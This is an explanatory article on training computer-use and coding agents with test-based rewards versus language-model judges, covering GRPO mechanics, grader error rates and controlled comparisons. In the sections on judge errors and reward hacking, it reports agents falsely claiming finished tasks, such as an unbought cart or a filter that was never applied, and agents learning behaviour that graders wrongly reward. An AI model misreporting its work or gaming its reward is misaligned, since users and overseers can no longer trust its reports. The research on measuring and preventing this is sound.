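# Training agents with programmatic rewards or with language-model judges: what controlled comparisons show

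## What are the two kinds of reward, and when is a comparison of them controlled?

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, some procedure turns the attempt into a number called the reward, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers use this method to train agents, which here means language models that act over many steps using tools such as a browser, a desktop or a code repository.

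A programmatic reward comes from a program that checks the result of an agent's work, for instance by running a test suite on the code it edited. A judged reward comes from a language model that reads the record of the attempt and grades it. A program applies the same check every time, but somebody has to write that check for each task. A language model can grade almost any task, but it can also make mistakes on almost any of them. Few researchers have cleanly tested which kind of reward trains better agents.

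### The training loop

An attempt starts with an instruction in ordinary language and a computer in a prepared state. The agent receives an observation, such as a screenshot or the output of a command, and chooses an action, such as clicking at a set of coordinates, typing a string or running a file. The action changes the computer, the agent gets a new observation, and the cycle repeats until the agent declares the task finished or runs out of steps. The trajectory is the full record of what the agent saw, did and finally handed in. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with earlier reinforcement learning on language models, where the episode ended after the model wrote one reply to one prompt.

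After the agent makes a batch of attempts, the reward procedure scores each one. The training program then changes the model's weights slightly, without using demonstrations of the right clicks, so that actions in high-scoring attempts become more likely and actions in low-scoring attempts become less likely.

An agent usually receives its score only at the end of a task. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, describe trajectories of 50 to 200 steps that typically earn 1 for a completed task and 0 at every step before that, so a single score covers perhaps a hundred decisions. The model also learns the purpose of the task only through this score, and it can learn to exploit any gap between the two. Behaviour that raises the training reward without achieving the task's purpose is called reward hacking.

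### Two tasks with a program as referee

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has 369 tasks on a real Ubuntu desktop running in a virtual machine. In one of them, a user asks for help getting rid of the tracking things Amazon might have saved. The agent has to work out that this means browser cookies, find the right page in Chrome's settings and delete them. When it stops, a script fetches Chrome's cookie data from the virtual machine and checks whether Amazon's cookies are gone, regardless of how the agent removed them.

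Most of the benchmark's checks have two parts. A "getter" function extracts the relevant part of the final state (a saved spreadsheet, a settings file, the text in a window), and an evaluator function compares it with what the task requires. The reward ranges from 0 to 1, with fractions for partial success. In 30 tasks the request is impossible, and the agent earns its reward by declaring failure.

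Scripts like these take a long time to write and check. Xie and colleagues wrote 134 different evaluation functions and estimated that this took roughly two hours of a graduate student's time per task, followed by several hundred more hours of checking. For some instructions, nobody could write such a script. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking an agent to draw a picture, since there is no limit to the acceptable results.

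Code can be checked with tests that programmers already write. *SWE-bench* (2023) collects 2,294 problems from real GitHub issues in 12 popular Python repositories. The agent gets the code base and the text of the issue, and has to edit the code. According to the survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), the benchmark's makers took merged pull requests that included changes to the project's tests, ran those tests before and after the developers' fix, and kept the cases where the tests failed before and passed after.

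Suppose an issue reports that a date parser crashes on leap days. The developers' pull request fixed the parser and added a test that parses 29 February, which fails on the old code. The agent's patch must make that test pass without the agent having seen it. Under the rule in *Kozuchi Agent* (2026), the patch must also keep the existing regression tests passing, so a patch that fixes leap days but breaks every other date would fail. An agent's resolve rate is the share of issues it solves in this sense, and researchers commonly measure it on SWE-bench Verified, a human-vetted subset of 500 issues.

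### The same tasks in front of a judge

The usual kind of language-model judge cannot open Chrome's cookie store, so on the cookie task it has to decide from the instruction, the screenshots and the list of actions whether the agent did the job.

SeekJudge, the system that Wan and colleagues built, divides this reading among four roles that one model of 9 billion parameters plays:

- Condense compares the screenshots before and after each action and writes a few lines on what changed.
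- Ground works out which button or field a raw click at some pair of coordinates actually hit.
- Seek reads the resulting text timeline of the whole trajectory. Where the timeline lacks evidence, it picks one screenshot and asks a question about it.
- Analyze looks at that one screenshot and answers.

In the cookie task, one of Seek's questions might be whether the list of stored site data still showed an Amazon entry after the last click. After at most eight rounds, Seek must score the trajectory from 0 to 100 on seven criteria, such as how much of the goal the agent completed and how reliable the evidence of success is, and assign each step to one of nine classes.

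A small regression model combines the seven scores into one trajectory score, and a fixed table gives each step class a value, from +0.15 for a step that completes a sub-goal down to −0.15 for a wrong action that spoils the result. The reward is the trajectory score plus twice the average step value. For example, an attempt might have a trajectory score of 0.60 and ten steps, of which two complete a sub-goal, one is a wrong action that spoils the result and seven are neutral. The step values sum to 0.15 and average 0.015, so the reward is 0.63. Researchers use the term "granularity" for whether a reward is pass or fail, a continuous score, or a score for each step.

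A script and a judge can each accept a result that the other rejects. If the agent removes the visible Amazon entry but a cookie from a related domain remains out of view, the judge may accept what the script rejects. If the agent deletes every cookie in the browser, a script that checks only for Amazon's will pass it, though a judge might reasonably mark it down. Both kinds of reward make mistakes. *OSReward (2026)* finds that judges' most common mistake is accepting incomplete tasks as successes.

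For repository issues, *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) trained a learned verifier, a type of judge that learns from labelled trajectories to predict success. This one reads the whole trajectory and outputs YES for resolved or NO for unresolved. The score is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO, so probabilities of 0.6 for YES and 0.2 for NO give a score of 0.75.

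The verifier gives that score without running any tests, but Shum and colleagues trained it on labels that came from fail-to-pass tests. It is therefore a learned estimate of the programmatic reward, and it can also score attempts at issues that have no tests. Its calibration is how closely its scores match how often those attempts succeed, such as whether about three quarters of the attempts it scores at 0.75 succeed.

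### Rewards that fall in between

Patch similarity falls between tests and judges. A program computes it, so it counts as programmatic, but the program runs none of the agent's code. It scores how closely the agent's change matches the change the developers made. It is easy to set up because any past pull request supplies a reference, but it can give a correct patch a low score. In the leap-day example, if the developers repaired the parser and the agent repaired the calendar function that the parser calls, both patches may pass every test while sharing hardly a line. Xie and colleagues make the same criticism of older agent benchmarks, which assumed a single solution for each task and penalised correct alternatives.

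Hybrid rewards add a judge's score to the programmatic outcome. In Shum and colleagues' version, the tests set a base of 1 for a resolved issue, 0 for an unresolved one and −0.5 for an attempt the agent never finished, and the verifier adds a score between 0 and 1. A failed patch that the verifier rates at 0.9 earns 0.9, while a passing patch rated at 0.1 earns 1.1. The verifier can change the ranking of attempts with the same outcome, but it cannot make a failed attempt earn more than a successful one.

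Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, give the judge much less influence over the reward. The judge is the model they are training. It compares pairs of trajectories that had the same test result, and a formula converts its preferences into a small bonus or penalty. In their main set-up it ranks only failed trajectories, which earn between −0.15 and 0.15, while passing ones earn exactly 1. The judge also sees the developers' reference patch, which the agent never sees.

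### What GRPO does with the number

The training method decides what a reward is worth. *DeepSeekMath (2024)* introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, for mathematics problems, and Hu and colleagues count it as the dominant method for training graphical-interface agents through live interaction. Earlier methods trained a second model, about as large as the first, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO does without it. The agent attempts the same task several times, and the group's own average serves as the expectation. Each attempt then gets an advantage:

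advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

A positive advantage makes the actions in that attempt more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely.

If two of eight attempts at the leap-day issue pass the tests, the rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Each passing attempt gets (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, about +1.73, and each failing one gets −0.25 ÷ 0.433, about −0.58. These figures use the population standard deviation, as Wu and colleagues do. *OR Else (2026)* points out that the result depends on this convention, and the sample standard deviation would give +1.62 and −0.54.

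Rarity matters too. Had only one attempt passed, its advantage would be +2.65.

Now suppose all eight fail. Every reward is 0, the mean is 0, and every advantage is 0. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) The agent has spent eight long attempts and the training program learns nothing from them. The same happens when all eight pass. A judge with a graded score would still separate the failures, as these invented scores show:

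| Attempt | Test reward | Advantage from tests | Judge's score | Advantage from judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | +2.36 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | +0.47 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.47 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.47 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.94 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.94 |

Groups like this are common on hard tasks. An agent that solves a task one time in twenty will fail all eight attempts about two-thirds of the time. This is the main mechanical argument for judged and hybrid rewards.

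Because GRPO rescales every group, dividing all eight of the judge's scores by ten leaves the advantages unchanged. Wan and colleagues note that, with their own reward, only the relative order of attempts at one goal reaches the agent, not their absolute scores. The danger is that a judge whose scores for eight equally hopeless attempts differ only by noise will push the model about as hard as a judge that rightly scores one nearly correct patch above the rest. Tests that give all eight attempts zero avoid this harm because every advantage is then zero.

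Ordinary GRPO also gives every step of an attempt the same advantage, so a successful run reinforces its wasted clicks along with its good ones. A clipping rule limits the damage from any single update. With Wan and colleagues' settings, the training objective offers no further gain once an action's probability leaves the range of 0.8 to 1.28 times its old value.

### What makes a comparison controlled

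A comparison of two rewards is controlled when only the reward differs. Copies of the same starting model train on the same tasks, with the same method and budget, and are evaluated with the same outcome measure. This measure determines which trained agent is better. The program or judge that supplied one of the rewards can also serve as the outcome measure, but training and evaluation are separate uses.

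Wan and colleagues' experiment is an example of a controlled comparison. They started from two models, UI-TARS-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, and trained a separate agent for each of three groups of OSWorld tasks: Chrome, the presentation program Impress, and the operating system. Every run used GRPO with groups of eight attempts and lasted 75 training steps. One arm used OSWorld's scripts for its rewards, one used SeekJudge's scores, and two used other judges. Every 15 steps, the researchers tested each agent three times on held-out tasks, using OSWorld's scripts to count successes. They also repeated some runs, which matters because reinforcement learning is noisy. Test success for the same arm varied with a standard deviation of about 2 points.

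They describe their study as the first to train with a model-based reward in place of the native rule and compare the two. That may well be right for computer-use tasks. But seven months earlier, Shum and colleagues had compared training with only a verifier to training with only tests on repository issues, using the same base model and agent software.

Most published evidence comes from weaker designs. One is to compare the new agent with another team's system. For example, *DeepSeekMath* reports that its 7-billion-parameter model beats all the open-source models of up to 70 billion parameters that it was tested against. Because those models also differ in data, size and training, the result is good evidence about the whole recipe but very little evidence about the reward.

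The other is to compare the trained agent with the same model before training. *DeepSeekMath* also does this, and finds improvement on every benchmark. Because this design holds the starting model fixed, it can show that training with the reward improved the model, but not whether a different reward would have improved it more. According to Wan and colleagues, three earlier systems that train agents on judged rewards, OpenWebRL-Judge, OS-Themis and VAGEN, were compared only with other judged rewards or with the untrained model. Their gains, however large, don't show what a programmatic reward would have achieved.

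A comparison can also look controlled but change two things at once. *DeepSeekMath* compares GRPO with Online RFT, a simpler method that fine-tunes the model on its own correct answers. In that analysis, Online RFT uses a rule-based reward and GRPO uses a trained reward model, so any gap between them could come from the method or from the reward.

Even the strict definition leaves some choices open. An equal budget usually means equal numbers of attempts and updates, but the judged arm still uses more computing because the judge is a large model that has to run on every trajectory. Replacing a pass-or-fail script with a judge that gives graded scores also changes both the source of the reward and its granularity, so any improvement in the agent might come entirely from the finer scale. Wan and colleagues tried to separate these effects by training one more arm, on the Impress tasks, in which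 SeekJudge could return only pass or fail.

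## How often is each reward wrong before training starts?

In Wan and colleagues' experiment, OSWorld's scripts both supplied one arm's reward and decided which arm won. A script's mistakes can therefore distort both the training and the comparison, and if the script makes the same mistake both times, the arm trained on it gets credit for learning it. So it matters how often scripts, tests and judges are wrong when people check the same attempts, and whether they wrongly pass or wrongly fail them.

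### Measuring a grader

In an invented example, a judge scores ten attempts that people have already labelled. The four successes score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, and the six failures score 0.75, 0.6, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The judge accepts any score of 0.5 or higher, so it accepts three successes and two failures, which are false acceptances. It also rejects the success that scored 0.4, which is a false rejection.

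| Measure | What it is | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of accepted attempts that really succeeded | 3 of 5, or 60% |
| Recall | Share of real successes that the grader accepted | 3 of 4, or 75% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 67% |
| Accuracy, or agreement | Share of all verdicts that match the human label | 7 of 10, or 70% |
| AUC | Chance that a random success outscores a random failure | 21 of 24 pairs, or 0.875 |
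| Calibration error | Average gap between scores and actual success rates | 0.085 |

Calibration error measures the gap between average score and success rate within bands of attempts that have similar scores. The five accepted attempts average 0.75, but only 60% succeeded, a gap of 0.15. The five rejected attempts average 0.22, and 20% succeeded, a gap of 0.02. The bands are the same size, so the error is the plain average of the two gaps.

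AUC is the area under the curve that plots recall against the share of failures accepted as the threshold moves. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. AUC and calibration error both require scores, so neither is useful for a judge that returns only yes or no.

F1 and agreement can both make a bad grader look better than it is. If half the attempts succeeded, a judge that accepts everything has an F1 of 67%. If the agent fails 70% of the time, a judge that rejects everything agrees with people 70% of the time.

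### Scripts and tests against people

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,302 trajectories from agents built on four language models, working on 351 tasks from five web benchmarks. Six researchers who study web agents labelled each trajectory a success or a failure. Against those labels, the benchmarks' own programmatic checks had a precision of 83.8% and a recall of 55.9%, so most trajectories they accepted were successes, but they rejected about 44% of those the experts labelled successes.

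Some of these rejections are due to the answer's format. One task asks which national park is closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent correctly named Acadia National Park but got no credit because it answered in a full sentence and the check required an exact match with the park's name.

The best judge in the study was GPT-4o, which read the agent's actions and a text outline of the final web page. Unlike the programmatic checks, it accepted failures more often than it missed successes, with a precision of 69.8% and a recall of 83.1%. For every 100 real successes, the programmatic checks accept 56 of them along with about 11 failures, while the judge accepts 83 along with about 36 failures. The judge has the better F1, 75.9% against 67.1%, but F1 weights missed successes and accepted failures equally, and the two mistakes have different effects in training.

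These errors change benchmark results. On WebArena, a set of self-hosted websites, the GPT-4o agent's success rate was 42.3% when people graded it, 25.6% under the checks and 50.0% under the judge. An agent built on Qwen2.5-VL scored higher than the GPT-4o agent under the checks (29.5% to 25.6%) but lower when people graded both (33.3% to 42.3%). Similarly, in a training experiment, an arm that had learned to answer in the format the script accepts could outscore an arm that was right more often.

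Scripts may be wrong unusually often on web benchmarks that match strings. Wan and colleagues ran a judge built on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, over about 1,000 computer-use trajectories that programmatic checks had labeled. The judge and the checks disagreed on only 71. A person re-examined those 71 without knowing which grader gave which verdict, and sided with the judge on 48 and the check on 23. If that reviewer was always right, the checks were wrong on about 5% of the trajectories and the judge on about 2%, leaving aside any that both got wrong. The judge did better, but the checks' error rate is still fairly low. This judge also costs about a hundred times as much to run as SeekJudge, so few people would use it to score every attempt in a training run.

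Even carefully written scripts need repairs. After Xie and colleagues released OSWorld in April 2024, users reported errors in its scripts. In July 2025, XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* announced a corrected version. The project's page asks researchers using the new version to compare their results with the new scores. Any agent that trained on the faulty scripts before the correction received some wrong rewards.

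Scripts also go out of date when the world changes. A check that stores the name of a company's chief executive becomes wrong when the company appoints a new one. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, re-examined 650 randomly chosen tasks from Mind2Web, an older benchmark of tasks on real websites, and found that 47% were no longer possible or had outdated reference solutions. Environments that run frozen copies of websites avoid this problem but cover fewer sites.

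Repository tests have both kinds of fault too. In the leap-day example, a test that parses 29 February 2024 would pass an incorrect patch that allows 29 February in every year. A test that also required an error message with exact wording the issue never mentioned would fail a correct patch that worded it differently. *CodeMidas* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites PatchDiff, which documents incorrect patches that SWE-bench's tests accepted, and the papers on two newer collections, SWE-bench Pro and SWE-rebench V2, which discuss tests that are too restrictive.

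CodeMidas is a pipeline that builds coding tasks and tests from existing software, and much of its work goes into catching these faults:

- The unfinished code must fail the tests in two fresh containers, and the original code must pass them in four.
- An agent reviews every assertion and removes demands that the task statement does not make, such as exact wording.
- A coding agent attempts each task four times, and a second agent reads the attempts and looks for correct solutions that failed or incorrect ones that passed. Ye and colleagues drop any task where it finds a defect in the tests.

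So the programmatic reward in this pipeline still depends on a language model's judgement, but the model judges only once, before training, and the tests do the scoring after that.

The filtering seems worthwhile. Ye and colleagues trained the same model on different sets of tasks, and 3,000 filtered tasks gave better results on three coding benchmarks than about 8,000 tasks built without cleaning and filtering. However, the filters also removed tasks that a strong model always solved or never solved, so the improvement can't be attributed to better tests alone.

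### Judges against people

Most published figures for judges are rates of agreement with people, and they fall in a fairly narrow range. Xue and colleagues had at least two people label every attempt by six agents on 300 tasks on live websites. Their judge, WebJudge, lists the task's requirements, picks out the relevant screenshots and then decides whether the attempt succeeded. It agreed with people 83.6% of the time when it ran on GPT-4o and 85.7% on the reasoning model o4-mini. A version that used a small trained model to pick the screenshots reached 87.0%. *Weblica* (Kar, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) reports 88% agreement for the GPT-4o judge that supplied its training reward on web tasks, but its appendix on the judge gives the prompt and not the number of attempts people checked. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 90% agreement for WebJudge on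 desktop tasks.

*Darwin Mobile Agent* (Beechey, Yuen and colleagues, 2026) compared a judge with human labels on 296 mobile-phone trajectories. The judge was right on 90% of the English tasks, with an F1 of 0.91, and on 89% of the Chinese tasks, with an F1 of 0.85. These figures are probably slightly high, because they come from the best of several prompts and input formats tried on labelled data.

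Agreement of 85% to 90% between judges and people is close to the agreement between two experts, who matched 89.3% of the time when the second relabelled one agent's WebArena attempts for Lù and colleagues. But four of the six agents that Xue and colleagues tested succeeded on only about 30% of tasks, so a judge that rejected everything would have agreed with people about 70% of the time on those agents.

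Agreement also hides the direction of the errors. WebJudge overestimated the success rate of all six agents when it ran on GPT-4o, and underestimated all six when it ran on o4-mini. OpenAI's Operator, for example, succeeded on 61.3% of tasks according to people, 71.8% according to the first version and 58.3% according to the second. AgentRewardBench shows the same thing with more graders:

| Grader on AgentRewardBench | Precision | Recall | F1 |
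|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmarks' own checks | 83.8 | 55.9 | 67.1 |
| GPT-4o judge (2025) | 69.8 | 83.1 | 75.9 |
| WebJudge on o4-mini (2025) | 82.0 | 47.8 | 60.4 |
| CUAJudge on GPT-5-mini (2026) | 75.2 | 53.6 | 62.6 |
| OS-Themis on Qwen3-VL-8B (2026) | 73.1 | 42.4 | 53.6 |
| SeekJudge-9B (2026) | 74.2 | 79.2 | 76.6 |

WebJudge on o4-mini has nearly the same error profile as the programmatic checks. It is usually right when it accepts but misses about half of the successes. So a judge isn't necessarily lenient, and its strictness depends on the model, the prompt and, if it gives a score, the threshold.

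The best F1 in the table barely changed between 2025 and 2026, though a 9-billion-parameter model now reaches it. To turn SeekJudge's seven scores into a verdict, Wan and colleagues fitted a step partly on this benchmark's labels. When they scored each trajectory with a fit that excluded it, F1 was 75.9, level with the GPT-4o judge. SeekJudge's AUC on the benchmark is 0.935.

Scores were all lower on harder cases. Wan and colleagues also built a benchmark of 278 trajectories, mostly ones that had left an earlier version of their own judge unsure. SeekJudge had an AUC of 0.808 on it. Codex with GPT-5.5 did best among the judges, with a precision of 87.2%, a recall of 70.3% and an F1 of 77.9%. The same Codex set-up had earlier flagged suspicious labels for people to review, which led to 12 corrections and may have helped its score slightly. An independent human expert who judged every trajectory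 once, blind, reached an F1 of 82.2% against the final labels. The expert therefore had a higher F1 than the best judge, but a larger share of the judge's positive verdicts were correct.

A common reason for false acceptances is that the judge accepts the agent's account of what it did. One task in AgentRewardBench asks the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put the cereal in the cart, told the user what it had found and stopped, but the judge recorded a purchase. In another case the agent repeatedly failed to apply a search filter, then wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim. Xue and colleagues trace the many false acceptances of an older judge, WebVoyager's, to invented claims in agents' final answers. That judge agreed with people only 73.9% of the time on GPT-4o.

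Long trajectories can also make judges less accurate. Wan and colleagues took 123 cases where a single screenshot was enough to settle the verdict, always gave the judge that screenshot, and then added more images. When the extra images were other screenshots from the same trajectory, F1 fell from 68% to 61%. When they were meaningless noise images of the same size, F1 stayed level up to eight images and then rose. This suggests that the drop came from the relevant-looking content rather than the added length. Precision fell from 56% to 45% while recall rose slightly, so the added screenshots made the judge more likely to accept a trajectory. The test covered only one judge, built on one 8-billion-parameter model, and bigger models may do better. But Lù and colleagues saw a smaller drop with GPT-4o mini, whose precision was 64.5% with a screenshot of the final page and 62.1% with the screenshot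 plus the page's text outline.

The question the judge is asked also matters. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) studied 25 customer-service agents, built from 14 models, for a shop and an airline. The agents had about 3,700 conversations, nearly all with simulated customers. A mostly deterministic program checked whether the agent had done the task in each conversation, for instance by inspecting the database afterwards, and 40.2% of the conversations failed.

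One judge received the whole record, including tool calls and the customer's goal, and graded whether the agent had followed policy and solved the problem. Of the conversations it accepted, 20.0% had failed, half the overall rate, and its AUC was 0.73. Another judge received only the conversation and graded how satisfied it would be as the customer. Of the conversations it found satisfying, 32.7% had failed, and its AUC was 0.49, no better than chance.

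People asked about satisfaction did no better. Three raters read a sample of 150 conversations, of which 57.3% had failed. They were satisfied with 40, and 23 of those (57.5%) had failed, so their satisfaction did not predict success. Judges with the full record did somewhat better on the same sample, but still not well. 47.6% of the conversations Claude Opus 4.8 accepted had failed, as had 50.9% of those GPT-5.5 accepted.

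When scores were averaged over many conversations, the full-record judge ranked the 25 agents in nearly the same order as the program did, with a rank correlation of 0.94. This helps a company choose between a strong agent and a weak one, but it is less useful for reinforcement learning, where the reward has to separate single attempts by the same agent. Even between whole agents, the judge ranked the worse one higher 31% of the time when their true success rates were within ten points of each other.

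### What each mistake does in training

GRPO turns each grader's mistakes into pushes on the agent's behaviour, and it is simple to work out how large the pushes are. These are the advantages in a group of eight attempts with a pass-or-fail reward:

| Real successes | What the grader did | Resulting advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Graded all eight correctly | Successes +1.73, failures −0.58 |
| 2 | Rejected one success | Accepted success +2.65, the other seven −0.38 |
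| 2 | Also accepted one failure | Both successes and that failure +1.29, the rest −0.77 |
| 1 | Rejected it | All 0 |
| 0 | Accepted one failure | That failure +2.65, the rest −0.38 |

A false rejection denies the agent a chance to learn from a success, and if another attempt in the group passed, it also pushes the agent mildly away from the rejected success. A false acceptance gives a failure the same reward as a real success in the same group. The last row of the table is the worst case. No attempt succeeded, so there should have been no update, but the agent gets the strongest push in the table towards something that doesn't work.

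That row comes up most often on hard tasks, where people also most want a judge. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of successes and 20% of failures. If the agent succeeds half the time, the judge's precision is 80%. If the agent succeeds one time in twenty, then out of 100 attempts the same judge accepts 4 of the 5 successes and 19 of the 95 failures, so its precision is 17%. A judge's precision on a benchmark is therefore a poor guide to its precision in training unless one knows how often the agent being trained succeeds.

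For these reasons, Lù and colleagues rank judges by precision first. They treat recall as an efficiency concern, since a grader that misses successes mostly slows training. By that standard, programmatic checks are a safer reward than language-model judges on AgentRewardBench, despite their poor recall. Whether more accurate judges train better agents is a separate question that requires experiments.

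The consistency of a grader's errors matters as well as their direction. Random errors don't consistently favour any behaviour, and they partly cancel over many groups. But if a grader makes the same error every time, the agent can learn the behaviour it wrongly rewards. A script that demands a bare answer will teach the agent to give bare answers, which is a small loss. A more serious case is a judge that mistakes a full cart for a purchase, which will teach the agent to stop before checking out.

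## On computer-use tasks, does an agent trained by a judge succeed as often?

On desktop tasks, whether an agent trained by a judge succeeds as often as one trained by scripts depends on the judge. Wan and colleagues trained agents with OSWorld's scripts and with three judges, and always counted successes with the scripts. Agents trained by SeekJudge, the researchers' own judge, solved somewhat more held-out tasks than agents trained by the scripts. Agents trained by the other two judges solved fewer, averaged over the two starting models.

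### The experiment in numbers

Wan and colleagues split each group of OSWorld tasks roughly in half. Chrome has 23 tasks for training and 23 for testing, Impress has 24 and 23, and the operating system has 12 and 12. Each agent trains on only one group, so the experiment compares small specialists rather than general agents.

In each of the 75 training steps, the agent attempts eight tasks eight times each, for 4,800 attempts per run. There are so few tasks that each Impress task comes up about 25 times, for about 200 attempts, and each operating-system task about 50 times, for about 400.

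In training, an attempt lasts at most 15 steps and the agent samples its actions with some randomness. In tests, it gets up to 25 steps and always chooses its most probable output. The reported test figure is the average of 15 passes over the held-out tasks, three at each of five points during training, so it reflects how quickly an agent improved as well as how good it was at the end. The scripts also decide every success, which slightly favors the script-trained agent.

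The other two judges are CUAJudge and OS-Themis. CUAJudge identifies a task's key requirements and key screenshots, then examines several images together to reach a verdict. OS-Themis uses several cooperating agents to check the evidence for each milestone in the task. In training, both supplied their usual pass-or-fail verdicts, while SeekJudge supplied a graded score.

### How SeekJudge reaches a score

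SeekJudge separates finding the decisive screenshot from reading it. Suppose the task is to turn the title of slide 3 red, but the agent turns the title of slide 2 red and declares the task finished. SeekJudge first builds a text timeline with two entries for each step, one written by Condense and one by Ground. For the step that changes the colour, Condense might write that a slide title turned red, and Ground that the click hit the red square in the colour menu.

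Neither entry is enough to tell which slide the agent changed. Seek therefore picks the screenshot taken after the colour change and sends Analyze a query about which slide is selected in the side panel. Analyze processes only that screenshot and returns slide 2. With this evidence, Seek moves on to scoring.

Its seven scores cover:

- how likely it is that the goal is impossible in this environment
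- how ambiguous the wording of the goal is
- how well the agent's exploration suited the task
- how much of the agent's route was redundant
- how reliable the evidence of success is
- how reliable the evidence of failure is
- how much of the goal the agent correctly completed

In the example, the last score should be close to zero, because work on the wrong target earns no credit under the scoring prompt, however well the agent did it. The prompt also includes a warning that an agent's claim to have finished does not prove that it did, which is meant to address the most common cause of false acceptances.

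The regression model that combines these scores consists of many small decision trees, which Wan and colleagues fitted to human verdicts. These are the nine step classes and their values:

| Step class | What the agent did | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone | Completed a sub-goal | +0.15 |
| Correct decision | Chose the right option where matching words was not enough | +0.10 |
| Error correction | Reversed an earlier wrong action | +0.05 |
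| Neutral | Followed the correct workflow without doing anything notable | 0 |
| Off path | Took a detour or followed a wrong strategy | −0.05 |
| Missed correction | Carried on past a clear sign of a problem | −0.05 |
| Meaningless | Needlessly repeated an action after seeing its result | −0.05 |
| Wrong action | Made a mistake that a later step used or that spoiled the result | −0.15 |
| False claim | Declared an unfinished task complete, with no earlier wrong action to blame | −0.15 |

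The reward is the trajectory score plus twice the average step value, so the step values can raise or lower the reward by at most 0.3. Averaging means an agent gains nothing by padding an attempt with extra steps, but it also reduces the penalty for each mistake in a longer attempt. One wrong action lowers the reward by 0.06 in an attempt of five steps and by 0.02 in an attempt of fifteen. Wan and colleagues chose the weight of 2 before training and tried no other value.

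Now suppose a second attempt at the slide task goes to slide 3 and correctly picks the font-colour icon, but declares success without applying the colour. If both attempts take five steps and have a trajectory score of 0.10, the attempt that turned the wrong title red gets a reward of 0.10 + 2 × (−0.15 ÷ 5) = 0.04. The attempt that never applied the colour gets 0.10 + 2 × ((0.10 − 0.15) ÷ 5) = 0.08. A script gives both attempts zero. With SeekJudge's reward, GRPO can push the agent slightly towards the attempt that came closer to completing the task.

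This only helps if the step classes are accurate, and they are fairly noisy. Wan and colleagues classified 254 steps themselves and agreed with the judge on 130. Of the 27 steps that the judge labelled as wrong actions, they labelled 4 as wrong actions and 16 as neutral.

The model that plays all four roles is a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on the outputs of larger models. The researchers labelled a small set of trajectories by hand and revised their prompts until a DeepSeek model's scores were close to the human scores. They then ran the whole procedure on 11,094 trajectories, using DeepSeek V3.2 for text and Gemini 3.0 Flash for images, and fine-tuned the Qwen model on the resulting records. None of those trajectories used a goal from OSWorld.

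Judging adds some time to each training run. Condense and Ground don't depend on the agent's next action, so they can run while the computer carries out an action. This overlap cut the time per round of interaction from 58.5 to 48.8 seconds, and the part not spent on the agent or its computer from 18.3 to 7.9 seconds.

### Success on held-out tasks

These are the average success rates on held-out tasks across Chrome, Impress and the operating system, in per cent:

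| Reward used in training | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Gap to scripts | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gap to scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld's scripts | 22.9 | | 30.2 | |
| CUAJudge | 24.5 | +1.6 | 25.1 | −5.1 |
| OS-Themis | 22.5 | −0.4 | 25.6 | −4.6 |
| SeekJudge | 28.0 | +5.1 | 31.6 | +1.4 |

Averaged over both starting models, agents trained with SeekJudge scored a little over 3 points higher than agents trained with scripts. Agents trained with CUAJudge scored about 2 points lower than the script-trained agents, and those trained with OS-Themis scored 2.5 points lower. The results depended heavily on the starting model. With UI-TARS, CUAJudge and OS-Themis did about as well as the scripts. With Qwen3-VL, they did clearly worse, and SeekJudge's lead was small enough to be noise.

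Wan and colleagues describe SeekJudge as the first judge to match or surpass scripts in this kind of training. The Qwen3-VL result fits "match" and the UI-TARS result fits "surpass", though a good part of the UI-TARS lead comes from the Impress tasks. SeekJudge beat the scripts by 8.4 points on those tasks and by an average of about 3.4 points on the other two groups.

Averaged over both models and all three groups, the SeekJudge agents had the highest success rate at each of the five test points. The script-trained agents improved steadily. The CUAJudge and OS-Themis agents had a lower success rate at step 75 than at step 15, so the 60 extra steps of training did not help and probably did some harm. A judge's systematic mistakes could cause this decline, because longer training with GRPO gives the agent more time to learn them. Wan and colleagues also logged how often judges and scripts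 passed attempts during training, to look for reward hacking.

Even the best arm failed about seven in ten held-out tasks. The results table has no row for the untrained models, so it shows how the rewards rank against each other but not how much, if at all, training with each one improved on the starting model.

### Why the scripts win on training tasks and lose on new ones

Wan and colleagues also report success on the training tasks, as counted by the scripts. For UI-TARS on Impress, training-task success ranks the arms very differently from held-out success. Each held-out figure comes from 345 attempts (23 tasks, each tested 15 times).

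| Reward used in training | Success on training tasks | Success on held-out tasks | Held-out successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripts, pass or fail | 43.0% | 30.4% | 105 of 345 |
| SeekJudge, pass or fail | 21.1% | 35.9% | 124 of 345 |
| SeekJudge, continuous score | 24.3% | 33.6% | 116 of 345 |
| SeekJudge, continuous score and step scores | 30.1% | 38.8% | 134 of 345 |

The script-trained agent's success rate was 13 points higher than the best SeekJudge agent's on the training tasks but 8 points lower on the held-out tasks. It led on the training tasks partly because the same 24 scripts both provided its reward and measured its success, so GRPO reinforced whatever made them pass.

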